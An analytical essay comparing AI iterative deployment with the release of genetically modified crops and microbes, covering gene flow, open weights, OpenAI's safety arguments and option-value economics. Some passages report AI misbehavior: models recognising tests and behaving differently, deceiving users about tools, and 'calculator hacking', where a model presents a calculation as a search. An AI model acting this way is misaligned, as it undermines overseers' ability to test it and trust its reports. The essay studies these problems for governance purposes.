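# Releasing AI models to learn their risks: lessons from genetically modified organisms

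## Background: what it means to release an organism or an AI model

Releasing an organism or an AI model means letting it out of the setting its makers control, such as a laboratory for a genetically modified crop or a company's computers for a model. Other people can't benefit from either until it is released. Several AI developers defend a practice they call iterative deployment, in which they release systems in successive steps and use what they learn from each release to make the next one safer. They argue that some risks appear only in use. Biologists, companies and regulators worked through a similar problem with engineered microbes and plants from the 1970s onward, and farmers have now grown the plants for thirty years. Whether that record is useful to AI developers depends on how similar the two kinds of release are, starting with what gets out and how.

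### Engineered organisms

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a plant, animal or microbe whose genome someone has changed. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth give roughly this definition in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*. They add that people mostly use the term for organisms made by genetic engineering, which means changing DNA with modern molecular techniques, often by inserting a gene from another species. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 has a broader definition. As Yusoff explains in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, it also covers organisms that inherit an engineered trait from a modified ancestor, which makes sense because GMOs can reproduce after they leave the laboratory.

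Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for a protein that kills caterpillars, so they make their own insecticide. In 1985 the Belgian company Plant Genetic Systems became the first to put this gene into a plant. *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) reports that the American firm Rohm & Haas, working with the Belgian company, used a ring of DNA from a plant-infecting microbe to insert the gene into tobacco, then tested the tobacco in fields in Florida and Mississippi in 1986.

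In the United States, a developer may grow an unapproved engineered plant in an outdoor test plot only after describing how it will keep the plant's genes from spreading, as Ellstrand notes in *"Born to Run"?* (2018). Selling the seed freely requires a further decision, called deregulation, in which officials consider whether the new gene will mix into other varieties or establish itself in uncultivated plants. In the European Union, a scientific panel assesses each application, and then the member states vote. Approval requires 55% of the states and 65% of the population.

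Lubieniechi and colleagues put the cost of getting a crop through regulation at more than $100 million. They have a reason to stress the figure because they favor lighter rules, but it would help explain why the industry became so narrow. In 2019 four crops (canola, corn, cotton and soy) covered more than 98% of the world's 190 million hectares of engineered plants. By 2024 the total had passed 218 million hectares in 31 countries (Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks, 2026, *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties*), and most of the plants still carried one or both of two traits, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. The thirty-year record therefore covers a very large area, but mostly only four species and two traits.

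### How genes leave a field

Gene flow is the movement of genes into other populations through pollen, seed or mating. Breeders tried to prevent it long before genetic engineering. They still isolate their plots from stray pollen, but they accept some contamination. Ellstrand cites an international standard under which peanut seed for further breeding must be at least 99.7% pure.

Pollen can reach the same crop in the next field or a wild relative in the hedge. Of the world's 25 most important crops, 22 exchange genes with uncultivated relatives, according to *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs*. A crop is unlikely to cross with wild plants where it has no compatible relatives nearby, as is generally the case for potatoes, maize, tomatoes and wheat outside the regions where they originated or diversified.

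Seed spreads too, and oilseed rape (canola is a type of it) is hard to contain. Its pods burst before and during harvest. *Genetic Diversity of Oilseed Rape Fields and Feral Populations* reports an average loss of 8,000 seeds per square metre, which is 9 to 56 times what the farmer sowed. Some lie dormant, for at least 5 years in Canadian studies and 17 in European ones, and then come up in a later crop. Farmers call these unsown plants volunteers. More seed spills from trucks and around ports. Ellstrand counts over 400 roadside and port-side populations containing engineered rape in Japan, which imports the grain but does not grow it.

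An engineered gene can escape cultivation more easily than it can persist in the wild. For it to settle in a wild population, the first hybrid has to be fertile, its descendants have to keep crossing with the wild plants, and the gene has to benefit the plants that carry it. Herbicide tolerance, for example, helps a weed where people spray that herbicide but does little for it elsewhere. Ellstrand's review covers 14 well-documented cases of escape, which together include more than a thousand free-living populations containing engineered plants. Only four of the cases involve truly wild or weedy-wild populations. Soybean, one of the most widely planted engineered crops, is not among the 14. Some biologists had called escape virtually certain for every engineered crop, but so far they have been wrong about several. Most of the 14 escapes have caused no known harm, though engineered canola has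 become an important weed in parts of Canada.

### Weights, hosted models and open weights

The models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks. Each consists of a fairly short program and an enormous list of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the training data, and nearly everything the model can do is stored in them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. People without the weights can only send it questions, if the owner allows it.

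Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Most of the argument concerns two parts of that scale, hosted models and models with open weights. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a contracted provider, and people use it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. The developer can watch for risky use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer or quickly change the model. With open weights, anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, then run and modify it. Outside researchers can study it far more closely, but the developer loses track of who is using it and for what, and users can remove safety controls such as content filters. Ordinary consumer hardware cannot run the largest models, so not everyone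 can use them even when the weights are open. Solaiman reserves the term "fully open" for releases that include the training data and the other components, which many downloadable models lack.

Biotechnology has a rough counterpart to this divide. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) separates engineered microbes that make insulin in industrial vats from those that are themselves the product and must live outdoors. A hosted model resembles the microbes in the vat, and a model with open weights resembles those released outdoors. The comparison is weaker for hosted models, however. Insulin is one known molecule, whereas a hosted model produces whatever its users manage to get out of it. A model that works as an agent (carrying out a task through many steps of its own) can also act on other people's computers while its weights stay in place. Opening a hosted model to the public is therefore still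 a release, because the developer gives up control over how the model is used, even while keeping control of the machine it runs on.

### Two histories in a few dates

Molecular biologists first spliced DNA from one microbe into another in the early 1970s. Some of them were alarmed enough to call for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Researchers met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025) to decide how to resume. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles they settled on to keep organisms from escaping: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk.

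The first authorised outdoor release of an engineered microbe came twelve years later. A California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, had altered two strains of bacteria by deleting the gene for a protein that helps ice form on leaves. It hoped the altered strains would crowd out the natural ones and protect crops from frost. The company applied for a field test in 1983, and the US Environmental Protection Agency approved one in November 1985 (EPA, 1985), but lawsuits, local opposition and the company's own premature use of the bacteria on rooftop trees delayed the test until 24 April 1987. That morning, a scientist in a protective suit sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants near Brentwood while an EPA crew ran some sixty vacuum pumps to catch drifting microbes. The company wanted to know how far the bacteria would travel, how long they would survive and how they would compete with native strains.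 Baskin, who was there, reported no problems by the end of the test. An engineered plant had already been released with much less controversy when disease-resistant tobacco was planted in Wisconsin on 30 May 1986. Commercial crops followed in the mid-1990s in Argentina, Canada and the United States.

The AI releases came much closer together. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. In 2020 it kept the weights of the larger GPT-3 private and sold access through an API. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a hosted chatbot that anyone could use. By then other groups were putting large models online for download, including BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers had built openly. Still, Solaiman found in early 2023 that the more powerful language models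 tended to be closed, especially those from large companies.

It took more than twenty years to get from the first gene-spliced microbe to a commercial crop, but less than four to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The release in the strawberry patch needed EPA approval, and a judge refused to block it only the day before it took place, but OpenAI set its own timetable for releasing GPT-2.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which host them. These models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. Western companies, such as Mistral in Paris, also release large open-weight models ("Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model", The Next Web, October 2026).

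### Earlier comparisons of AI with genetic engineering

The broadest comparison is a report from the think tank RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), which compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found that genetic engineering resembles AI in that private companies lead it, its own researchers often warn of its dangers, and it attracts large investments and high hopes. It differs in that the work nearly always involves physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, which existing law covers. Geneticists also broadly agreed on what the risks were, while AI researchers do not. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without such agreement, and points to the pause proposed in 2023, which even many of its signatories ignored. If AI turns out to be cheap to build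 and very dangerous, he would follow the example of genetic engineering and have trusted scientific bodies turn researchers' norms into guidelines.

This has two problems. First, Vermeer's genetic cases are the research moratorium of the 1970s and the editing of human embryos, so he leaves out crops, the engineered organisms that people have released on the largest scale. He counts genetic engineering as a technology with controllable physical assets, which is fair for organisms in a flask but much less so for rape seed beside a Japanese port. Second, he recommends the genetic model for a situation in which governments may be unable to control the hardware behind AI. The geneticists had control over their physical assets, which helped the model work the first time, and in that situation it would have to work without such control.

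After the Australian government suggested mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, Powles and Yusoff argued in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* that it should copy its own Gene Technology Regulator instead. They credit the regulator's success to three features: a single mission, to protect people and the environment; expert committees that shield its judgements from lobbying; and public consultation before any release into the wild. Yusoff's longer article, which focuses on AI in health care, explains that the law bans every "dealing" with a GMO, including making, breeding, supplying or possessing one, unless it fits a permitted category such as a licence or a low-risk exemption. The law applies whenever gene technology is used, whatever the product looks like, and the regulator never weighs economic benefit against risk. Under the European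 Union's AI Act, by contrast, the companies that provide high-risk systems manage much of the risk themselves.

Lubieniechi and colleagues blame this kind of trigger for pricing small companies and public laboratories out of crop engineering. Yet they also list Australia among the countries with sensible, science-based rules, so both sides cite the same regulator in support. Powles and Yusoff assert that strict licensing saves innovation but give no figures. An AI version of this licensing would also have to define what counts as a dealing, including whether people would need permission to possess a downloaded model, as they do for a GMO, or to retrain one at home.

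Others have drawn narrower lessons. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), the bioethicist Alta Charo discusses the value of regulating particular applications, which is nearly the opposite of the Australian approach. Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the Asilomar AI principles, drawn up at an invitation-only conference, for repeating the faults of the original 1975 Asilomar meeting. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the 1975 meeting as a small part of a longer process, in which towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued for months and then wrote stricter rules than the federal ones. *Genetically Modified Organisms* treats genetically modified crops as a precautionary tale for AI governance.

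Much of the disagreement comes from asking too much of the analogy. Little harm from engineered crops, or great harm, would predict the same for AI only if whatever caused that outcome is also present in AI. Vermeer himself repeats a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half." It is safer to use the older technology as a source of questions and look for the answers in AI. Spilled seed, for instance, raises the question of how model weights might get out by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before its planned release of the weights, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. But we can't predict the damage from leaked weights by looking at spilled seed. Engineered rape along Japanese roads has caused no known harm, and one likely reason is that herbicide tolerance gives little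 advantage to a plant that nobody sprays. Leaked weights, by contrast, work as well on a stranger's computers as on the developer's.

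## The argument that only release reveals the risks

OpenAI has publicly defended iterative deployment several times since 2022. Its reasons have changed, and it has conceded more to its critics in later statements.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI opened its API to outside developers and researchers in June 2020. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it claimed that real use had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. It had widened access to GPT-3 gradually, starting with a small group of private testers. It also limited how much each customer could request, ran pilot projects for riskier uses and reviewed incidents. It dropped the waiting list only when it felt more confident that it could catch misuse.

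By early 2025 OpenAI had a theory to support its practice. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can. On the "discontinuous" view, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly changes the world. Developers can then learn little from today's system, and can only practice for that moment by treating it with more caution than its abilities warrant. OpenAI says it handled GPT-2 this way. On the "continuous" view, which OpenAI now holds, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

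OpenAI deploys this way to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits in people's hands. The benefits are a reason to release any useful product, but they don't make the release safer. Adaptation might, and in *Our principles* (2026) Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives the example of using AI models to secure important software as models get better at hacking. But preparing for one model helps with the next only if the two are fairly similar.

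OpenAI also makes an exception for any future model whose risks are unacceptable even relative to its benefits. The company would probably test such a model in secure settings, and might then limit it to trusted users or release tools the model had built instead of the model itself. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's "OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure" (2026). Reuters, in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026), added that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Tests before release can evidently catch some serious problems.

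### Four premises

OpenAI doesn't set out its argument from learning as a list, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss important risks that use would reveal.
2. Lessons from one system carry over to the next.
3. The harm done while learning is small, and someone can correct it.
4. Someone observes what happens and acts on it.

The argument fails if any one of these assumptions is false. If tests caught everything important, a developer could learn the same things without exposing anyone to harm. If lessons didn't carry over, earlier releases wouldn't make later ones safer. If the harm were large or permanent, it would outweigh the value of the lesson, and if no one monitored the release, no one would learn from it. Whether harm stays small depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw a release, and whether anyone acts on the lesson depends on who does the monitoring.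 OpenAI has published its own evidence on what tests miss and what carries over.

### What laboratory tests miss

OpenAI aimed its rules and detection tools mainly at risks its research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. Over two years it stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. The misuse ranged far beyond propaganda and included role-play of racist fantasies and spam promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI says it had foreseen some of the misuse but underestimated how common it would be.

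OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's outputs as a safeguard, because earlier propagandists had written long pieces by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap hardly affected how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, were the bigger danger. Academic benchmarks were not much help either. Some used multiple-choice questions or measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while customers were asking the model to write freely.

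This is good evidence that tests miss some kinds of misuse, because it's hard to predict in a laboratory what strangers will want from a model, but weaker evidence that they miss important ones. Medical spam is a smaller problem than the propaganda and malware OpenAI had feared, and the company didn't say how often each kind of misuse occurred. We also don't know how much two years of research without customers would have taught, because nobody tried it.

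In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that companies could learn about risks without a general release. Drug companies must first test their products on informed volunteers in controlled trials, and he wants the same for AI. Such trials might well catch harm to the users themselves, such as anxiety, but they would be a poor way to discover medical spam, because spammers are unlikely to volunteer. Mizrahi also notes that drug trials continue after approval, to look for long-term effects in a larger population, so even in medicine researchers learn some things after release.

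OpenAI researchers have since measured how much the company's tests miss. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a newer model write a replacement. An automated grader checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the newer model's release, the team graded its real conversations the same way and compared the two sets of results. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

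To decide whether to launch a new model, OpenAI normally tests it on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The team looked at 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of them, about as well as tossing a coin. The replayed conversations were right in 12, though the sample is small.

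Testing is unreliable partly because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that GPT-5.2 labeled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Crops can't tell when they are being tested, although maize may grow differently in a greenhouse because the light and soil are different.

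Ordinary tests miss a lot, but developers can learn much about a new model by replaying conversations people had with an older one, which leaves less that they can learn only by releasing it. The older model can even be another developer's. When the team started from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

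The method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and some of the worst failures may be that rare. A general release would eventually reveal them, but only by letting them happen to someone. Replays also reuse old questions, so they can't show what people will try with a more capable model, and what people chose to do surprised OpenAI in 2022. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

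Developers can sometimes learn from a model's use without releasing it to the public. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model revealed failures the company's tests had missed.

Biologists made a similar but narrower claim about engineered organisms. *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms* encouraged small field tests where laboratory or greenhouse work justified them, under conditions that kept the organisms from spreading. The National Research Council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989), written to advise the US government, called field tests essential for learning how risky large-scale use would be. Both argued for moving from the laboratory to a confined plot, which is a much smaller step than selling seed to every farmer. Releasing a chatbot to anyone with an internet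 connection requires a stronger argument than they gave.

### Whether lessons carry over

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and is listed first on its 2022 account, is hardly an opponent of iterative deployment, but he objected to the 2025 statement. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that the statement misrepresents GPT-2. He said that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He considered GPT-2 an early example of iterative deployment and said OpenAI was now presenting it as the opposite. He worried that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone urging caution, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company stopped releasing models.

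Brundage seems to be right about the history. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, and Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry over it led the company to discover iterative deployment, though he still calls the worry misplaced. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, answers that this is hindsight. Nobody knew what GPT-2 would do, and the gradual release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop the release. Even if the worry was misplaced, that lesson comes from one fairly weak model and may not apply to a much stronger one.

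Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that lessons carry over so easily. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He said some of OpenAI's systems could be significantly different from those it had deployed before.

OpenAI could reply that progress has been gradual. It wrote in 2025 that models had grown steadily more useful over the years, so the world had encountered their abilities a little at a time. Mowshowitz disagrees, and lists several OpenAI systems that felt to him like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he fears that safety methods that worked on earlier models will stop working on some future one just as failures become more dangerous, because greater ability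 would cause both. He thinks developers should use their releases partly to work out when to stop.

A particular danger can appear suddenly even if average ability rises smoothly. An AI agent that completes only nine of the ten steps of a break-in steals nothing, but a slightly better agent completes all ten. Its developer then has no experience of the consequences.

The replay study offers some evidence on more ordinary behavior. The simplest forecast for GPT-5.4 was that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Nine of the 20 rates of misbehavior changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and by the team's main statistical measure, the replayed conversations predicted the rates no better overall than this simple forecast. So lessons did carry over between these two closely related models, as Trager would expect for models this similar. They were less useful for the other 11 kinds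 of misbehavior, whose rates changed more. Later models also aren't always better behaved. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's use of coding agents, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI has admitted much of this. In a 2025 statement, it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and Altman expects new behaviors to become harder to predict as the technology advances. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wanted developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It conceded that it would be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

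Two months later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, though much depends on who sets the thresholds and who judges the safeguards. The proposal makes most sense if experience with models below a threshold is not enough to show that a model above it is safe.

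### Familiarity: the crop version

Crop scientists had to decide how far experience with one plant applied to another. To help them, a National Research Council report proposed three questions about any planned field trial. Do we know the properties of the organism and of the place where it will grow? Can we confine or control it? What would probably happen if the organism or its new trait spread, or lasted longer than intended? If the trial closely resembled earlier ones that had posed negligible risk, it could go ahead under established practice. Otherwise, the decision depended on how well the organism could be confined and what would probably happen if it escaped.

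The Council called this first requirement familiarity, by which it meant knowing enough to judge the risk. It warned that "familiar does not necessarily mean safe". A biologist familiar with a microbe can refuse to release it because they know it is dangerous.

The Council could be fairly relaxed about crops because breeders had field-tested hundreds of millions of genetic variants over several decades. It saw no reason why an engineered crop should pose different risks from a conventionally bred one with a similar trait. If the trait was new to that plant, researchers should first test it in small plots where they could destroy the plants if something went wrong. Scientists had much less experience of releasing microbes, so fewer microbes would be cleared for trials. As field trials added to the evidence, the Council expected that whole classes of organisms might eventually need only minimal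 oversight. However, it was considering only small trials, not commercial planting.

In practice, many regulators have been less willing to generalize. The European Union, for example, approves engineered crops event by event. An event is a single insertion of new DNA into a plant's genome, from which a commercial line descends. Two lines of maize carrying the same gene can therefore need separate approvals. The gene may have landed in different places in the genome, and its location can affect how strongly it works and whether it disrupts one of the plant's own genes. AI developers similarly test each new model and publish the results in a document called a system card.

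The later record suggests this caution was reasonable. The Council thought highly domesticated crops were unlikely to become weeds. That has held so far for engineered soybean, but engineered canola has become a weed in parts of Canada. Someone who had studied herbicide tolerance only in soybean would not have predicted this.

GPT-5.4 looks like a new variety of a known crop, because many of its misbehavior rates closely matched those of GPT-5.2. An agent that can work for hours on other people's computers is harder to classify, even if it comes from the same series of models. It is probably closer to a known crop with an unfamiliar trait, planted in a new environment, than to a new species. It would not count as familiar under the Council's test, so the developer would have to show either that it can confine the agent or that little would happen if confinement failed.

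It is also harder to decide which AI models count as familiar. An engineer who inserts a gene usually knows which trait it should add. Training changes all of a model's weights together, and the developer finds out afterwards what the model can do. US policy in the 1980s gave little review to harmless microbes whose new genes came from the same genus. Critics thought this a serious mistake, but biologists could at least check which genus a microbe belonged to. An AI model's version number is a weaker guide to familiarity, because the company chooses it. Developers can collect far more observations of a single hosted model than a breeder can from a test plot. But they have to compare models to learn whether lessons from one apply to another, and they have only a few years' worth of large models to compare.

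### The commercial motive

Companies in both fields profit when people accept these arguments. Regulatory approval for an engineered crop is very expensive, so a seed company saves a great deal of money when officials agree that its crop is familiar.

Critics of OpenAI see a similar interest behind iterative deployment. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing and gave the company an excuse to release products without proper testing. Mowshowitz points out that, whether or not AI progress is continuous, ChatGPT brought OpenAI capital and attention and helped turn it into a product company. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes Altman's 2026 principles as partly a defense of OpenAI's business decisions.

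OpenAI has been fairly open about how safety and profit interact. In 2022 it reported that customers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its long-term safety research. It also warned that more powerful systems would often take longer to check, which would delay profits.

None of this makes the premises false. People did misuse GPT-3 in ways OpenAI hadn't expected, and soybean hasn't spread into hedgerows. But OpenAI sells the models, and it supplied nearly all the evidence about what people learned from releasing them. That evidence is a poor basis for the argument, just as a seed company's own trials would be a poor basis for declaring its crop familiar.

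The two industries do differ in when they earn revenue. A small field trial brings in no sales, so a seed company has a strong incentive to finish it and move on. An AI developer can charge for a hosted model while still learning what the model does, and loses revenue if it pauses the service to deal with what it finds.

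## When it pays to release in order to learn: the economics

Releasing a technology to learn about its risks may harm people in the meantime. Economists disagree about when the information justifies that risk, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from. Those who studied genetically modified (GM) crops mostly assumed learning by waiting, in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone releases the technology. OpenAI's argument depends on learning by release, in which information arrives only because people are using the technology.

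### A farmer who can wait

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the usual test of an investment, whether expected benefits exceed expected costs, can be too lenient. If the investor can't undo the investment, could delay it, and expects to know more later, the expected benefits should exceed the expected costs by some margin to justify investing now. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

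In *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens explain the idea with a farmer deciding whether to switch to sugar beet engineered to tolerate a herbicide. He would need a new planting machine, which would cost him 1,600 euros after he sold the old one. The new beet would earn him an extra 300 euros a year if the price of beet turned out high and 100 euros if it turned out low. Both are equally likely, and he will know which after a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the average gain of 200 euros a year forever is worth 2,000 euros today. Subtracting the cost of the machine leaves an expected value of 400 euros, so by the usual test he should buy it now.

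Suppose he waits a year instead. If the price is high, he buys the machine and gains 1,400 euros, which is worth 1,273 euros today. If the price is low, he would lose 600 euros by buying, so he keeps his old machine and loses nothing. Waiting is worth half of 1,273, or 636 euros, 236 euros more than buying now.

Waiting does cost him money. If he had to buy the machine next year whatever happened to the price, his 400 euros would arrive a year late and be worth only 364. Being free not to buy if the price turns out to be low adds 273 euros, which is the quasi-option value.

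Buying at once becomes the better choice if we change either of two details. If the farmer could return the machine for the full 1,600 euros, buying at once would be worth about 673 euros, because he would collect the first year's income and could still get out if the price was low. Buying at once would also be better if he could find out whether the beet paid only by growing it, perhaps because he was unsure how it would do in his soil. He would then learn nothing by waiting, and buying now would be worth 400 euros, compared with 364 if he waited a year. Much of the disagreement about releasing AI models is over whether their developers are in the position of the original farmer or one of these others.

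Some benefits are irreversible too. If the farmer received a one-off grant of 500 euros for switching, buying now would be worth 900 euros and waiting 864, so he would no longer wait. A crop that needs less pesticide is somewhat like the grant, because it prevents some lasting damage to wildlife and farmers' health, and that gain remains even if farmers later give up the crop. In the economists' calculations, each euro of irreversible benefit offsets one euro of irreversible cost.

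Demont and colleagues also point out that biologists and economists can mean different things by "reversible". Insects that have become resistant to a Bt crop may become vulnerable again some years after farmers stop planting it. To a biologist this is reversible, but nobody gets back the money lost in between. In a made-up example with these features, adopting Bt maize at once is worth 60 euros and waiting a year is worth 171. The developer of a hosted AI model can likewise replace it with an earlier version within hours, but that doesn't return the money a fraudster stole with the model's help.

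### A release rule for sugar beet

Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, applied this reasoning to the European Union's decision on whether to allow the herbicide-tolerant beet at all. Their rule is to release the crop if

W > γ(I − R)

Here W is the net reversible benefit, which in their estimates is the extra profit beet growers make until they stop planting the modified beet. I is the irreversible cost, such as a loss of biodiversity or the spread of the new gene to wild beet. R is the irreversible benefit of using less pesticide and diesel. The hurdle rate, γ (gamma), is greater than one, whereas an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would set it equal to one.

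The hurdle rate comes from the theory of financial options. Demont and colleagues treat W as a quantity that drifts and fluctuates at random, much as a share price does. The right to release the crop at some later date is then worth F = A·W^β, where A is a constant and β is a number above one that depends on interest rates and on how fast and how erratically W grows. Two conditions hold at the best moment to release:

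- The right to release is worth exactly what releasing would bring, so F = W − I + R.
- A small change in W changes both by the same amount, so the slope of F is 1. Otherwise it would be better to release a little earlier or later.

The slope of A·W^β is βF/W, so the slope condition means F = W/β. Putting this into the equation for F gives W = [β/(β − 1)] × (I − R), and β/(β − 1) is the hurdle rate. When profits are more erratic, β is closer to one and the hurdle is higher.

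Nobody had a reliable figure for I. So the economists turned the rule around and asked how large the irreversible cost could be before the EU ought to wait:

I* = W/γ + R

For the EU as a whole, W was €199 per hectare per year, R was €1.59 and the hurdle rate, γ, was 1.67. The largest tolerable irreversible cost, I*, was therefore €121 per hectare. With a hurdle rate of one, it would have been about €201, so allowing for uncertainty lowered the limit by €80. The effect varied a lot by country. Finland stood to gain more per hectare than France (€251 against €179), but Finnish beet profits had been much more erratic. Finland's hurdle rate was therefore 3.69, compared with 1.25 for France, and it could tolerate only €69 of irreversible cost per hectare, compared with €145 for France.

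Across the EU the limit came to €103 million a year, or about €1 per household.

The economists estimated the hurdle rate from how much beet profits varied between 1973 and 1995, so it reflects uncertainty about profits. To derive the rule, they assumed that the irreversible costs were known, but the argument over GM crops was mostly about how little anyone knew of those costs. If waiting would also have reduced that ignorance, the hurdle rate should have been higher than 1.67.

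### Was the EU right to wait?

In 1998 the EU in effect stopped approving GM crops. According to Demont and colleagues, this moratorium was correct for sugar beet if the average household valued the possible irreversible damage at about €1 a year or more. If households valued it at less, the benefits the EU gave up, about €169 million a year, were worth more than avoiding the possible damage.

The same three economists seem to have judged this differently at different times. In 2003 they doubted that the average household would accept the loss of biodiversity for as little as €1, given how reluctant Europeans were about GM food. In their later chapter, Demont and colleagues noted that the tolerable cost was 76 times the estimated irreversible benefit, although both covered much the same kinds of environmental effect. They found it hard to believe that the real costs could be that much larger.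 The two judgments are compatible because the first concerns what people would pay to avoid a loss and the second concerns the likely damage in the field. A government would probably have approved the beet if it counted only physical damage, but might well have refused if it also counted its citizens' unease.

The costs and benefits also fall on different people. Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007) applied the same rule to maize in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs) and other Benefits* and estimated that France was forgoing about €62 million a year by postponing Bt maize. As with beet, the tolerable cost was tiny per person but much larger per farm, which they saw as a problem for decision makers. A farmer has good reason to lobby for approval, while a household with a euro or less at stake has little reason to look into the matter.

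Waiting makes sense only if useful information arrives in the meantime. In *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve*, Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006) compared the case for Bt maize in 1995 and 2004. The hurdle rate for the EU had fallen, but the tolerable cost per household had barely changed, and they still saw a strong economic argument against immediate introduction. Nine years had brought new data on maize prices and yields, but they reported that evidence was scarce on the irreversible costs, which were the reason Europe had hesitated.

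Farmers in the United States, Argentina and Canada grew engineered crops throughout Europe's moratorium, and Europeans could observe the results. Europe was therefore learning partly from other countries' releases while it waited. Learning this way benefits whoever waits, but it only works if someone else releases.

The political scientist Meira Hanson makes a related objection in *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens*, arguing that quasi-option value assumes that more information will arrive. Much of the dispute about GM crops concerned ignorance, where people didn't know what they didn't know, and the knowledge they needed may ultimately depend on widespread cultivation. Hanson also questions whether anyone can subtract a gain in farmers' health from a loss of biodiversity, euro for euro, and adds that a decision not to introduce the crops is irreversible too.

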